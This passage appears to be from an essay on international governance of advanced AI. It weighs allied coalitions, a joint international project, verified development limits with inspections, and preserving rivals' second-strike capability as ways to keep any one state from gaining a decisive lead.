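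Sharing control with allies would also do nothing for countries outside the alliance. Ryan (2026) makes this objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, in response to the coalition that Amodei proposed again in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ryan argues that a closed group cannot inspect work done elsewhere, and that other countries will be reluctant to follow rules they did not help write. He wants a body with much wider membership to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

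A joint international project would go further, with countries building the most advanced AI together, but the host country could seize it. To guard against this with atomic plants, American officials proposed in 1946 to spread them among several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs. Doing the same for AI would mean moving a great deal of computing power, because the United States has most of the world's. If the members did spread it evenly, they could probably resist one that seized its share, but only because no member would have a decisive lead. The project itself might have such a lead, and its directors, like Dante's supreme judge, would then have no equal to restrain them.

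Verified limits would let each country keep its own AI but restrict how fast or how far each could develop it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their talks on AI to prepare ways of checking compliance. Ryan concedes that this is hard, noting that the United States walked away from negotiations on inspections for biological weapons in 2001. Inspectors also cannot stop a breach on their own. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

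Between states, the other side has to punish cheating itself, by cutting off trade, restarting its own work or sabotaging the cheater's, and it must detect the cheating in time. If capability grows tenfold a year, three months of undetected work would make the cheater about 1.8 times as capable, and its rival could probably still respond. If capability grows a thousandfold a year, the same three months would make the cheater about 5.6 times as capable. Verified limits may therefore prevent a decisive lead, but they are unlikely to restrain a state that already has one.

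American policy falls short of such limits. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But in early October President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

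The leader could also leave its rivals a secure second-strike capability by not building systems to hunt their submarines or disable their command networks. The rivals would not need a court or an ally to enforce the promise, because they could retaliate. When George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, Russia still had thousands of warheads and was in no danger of being disarmed. But AI might erode a deterrent in secret, and Russia or China could not easily check what American software could do.

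By definition, a state that leaves its rivals able to retaliate does not have a decisive lead over them. It could still be years ahead in medicine, industry and most kinds of weapons, and its rivals would have less reason to bomb its data centres. Leaving rivals able to retaliate would not help Canada or Denmark, which have no nuclear weapons of their own.
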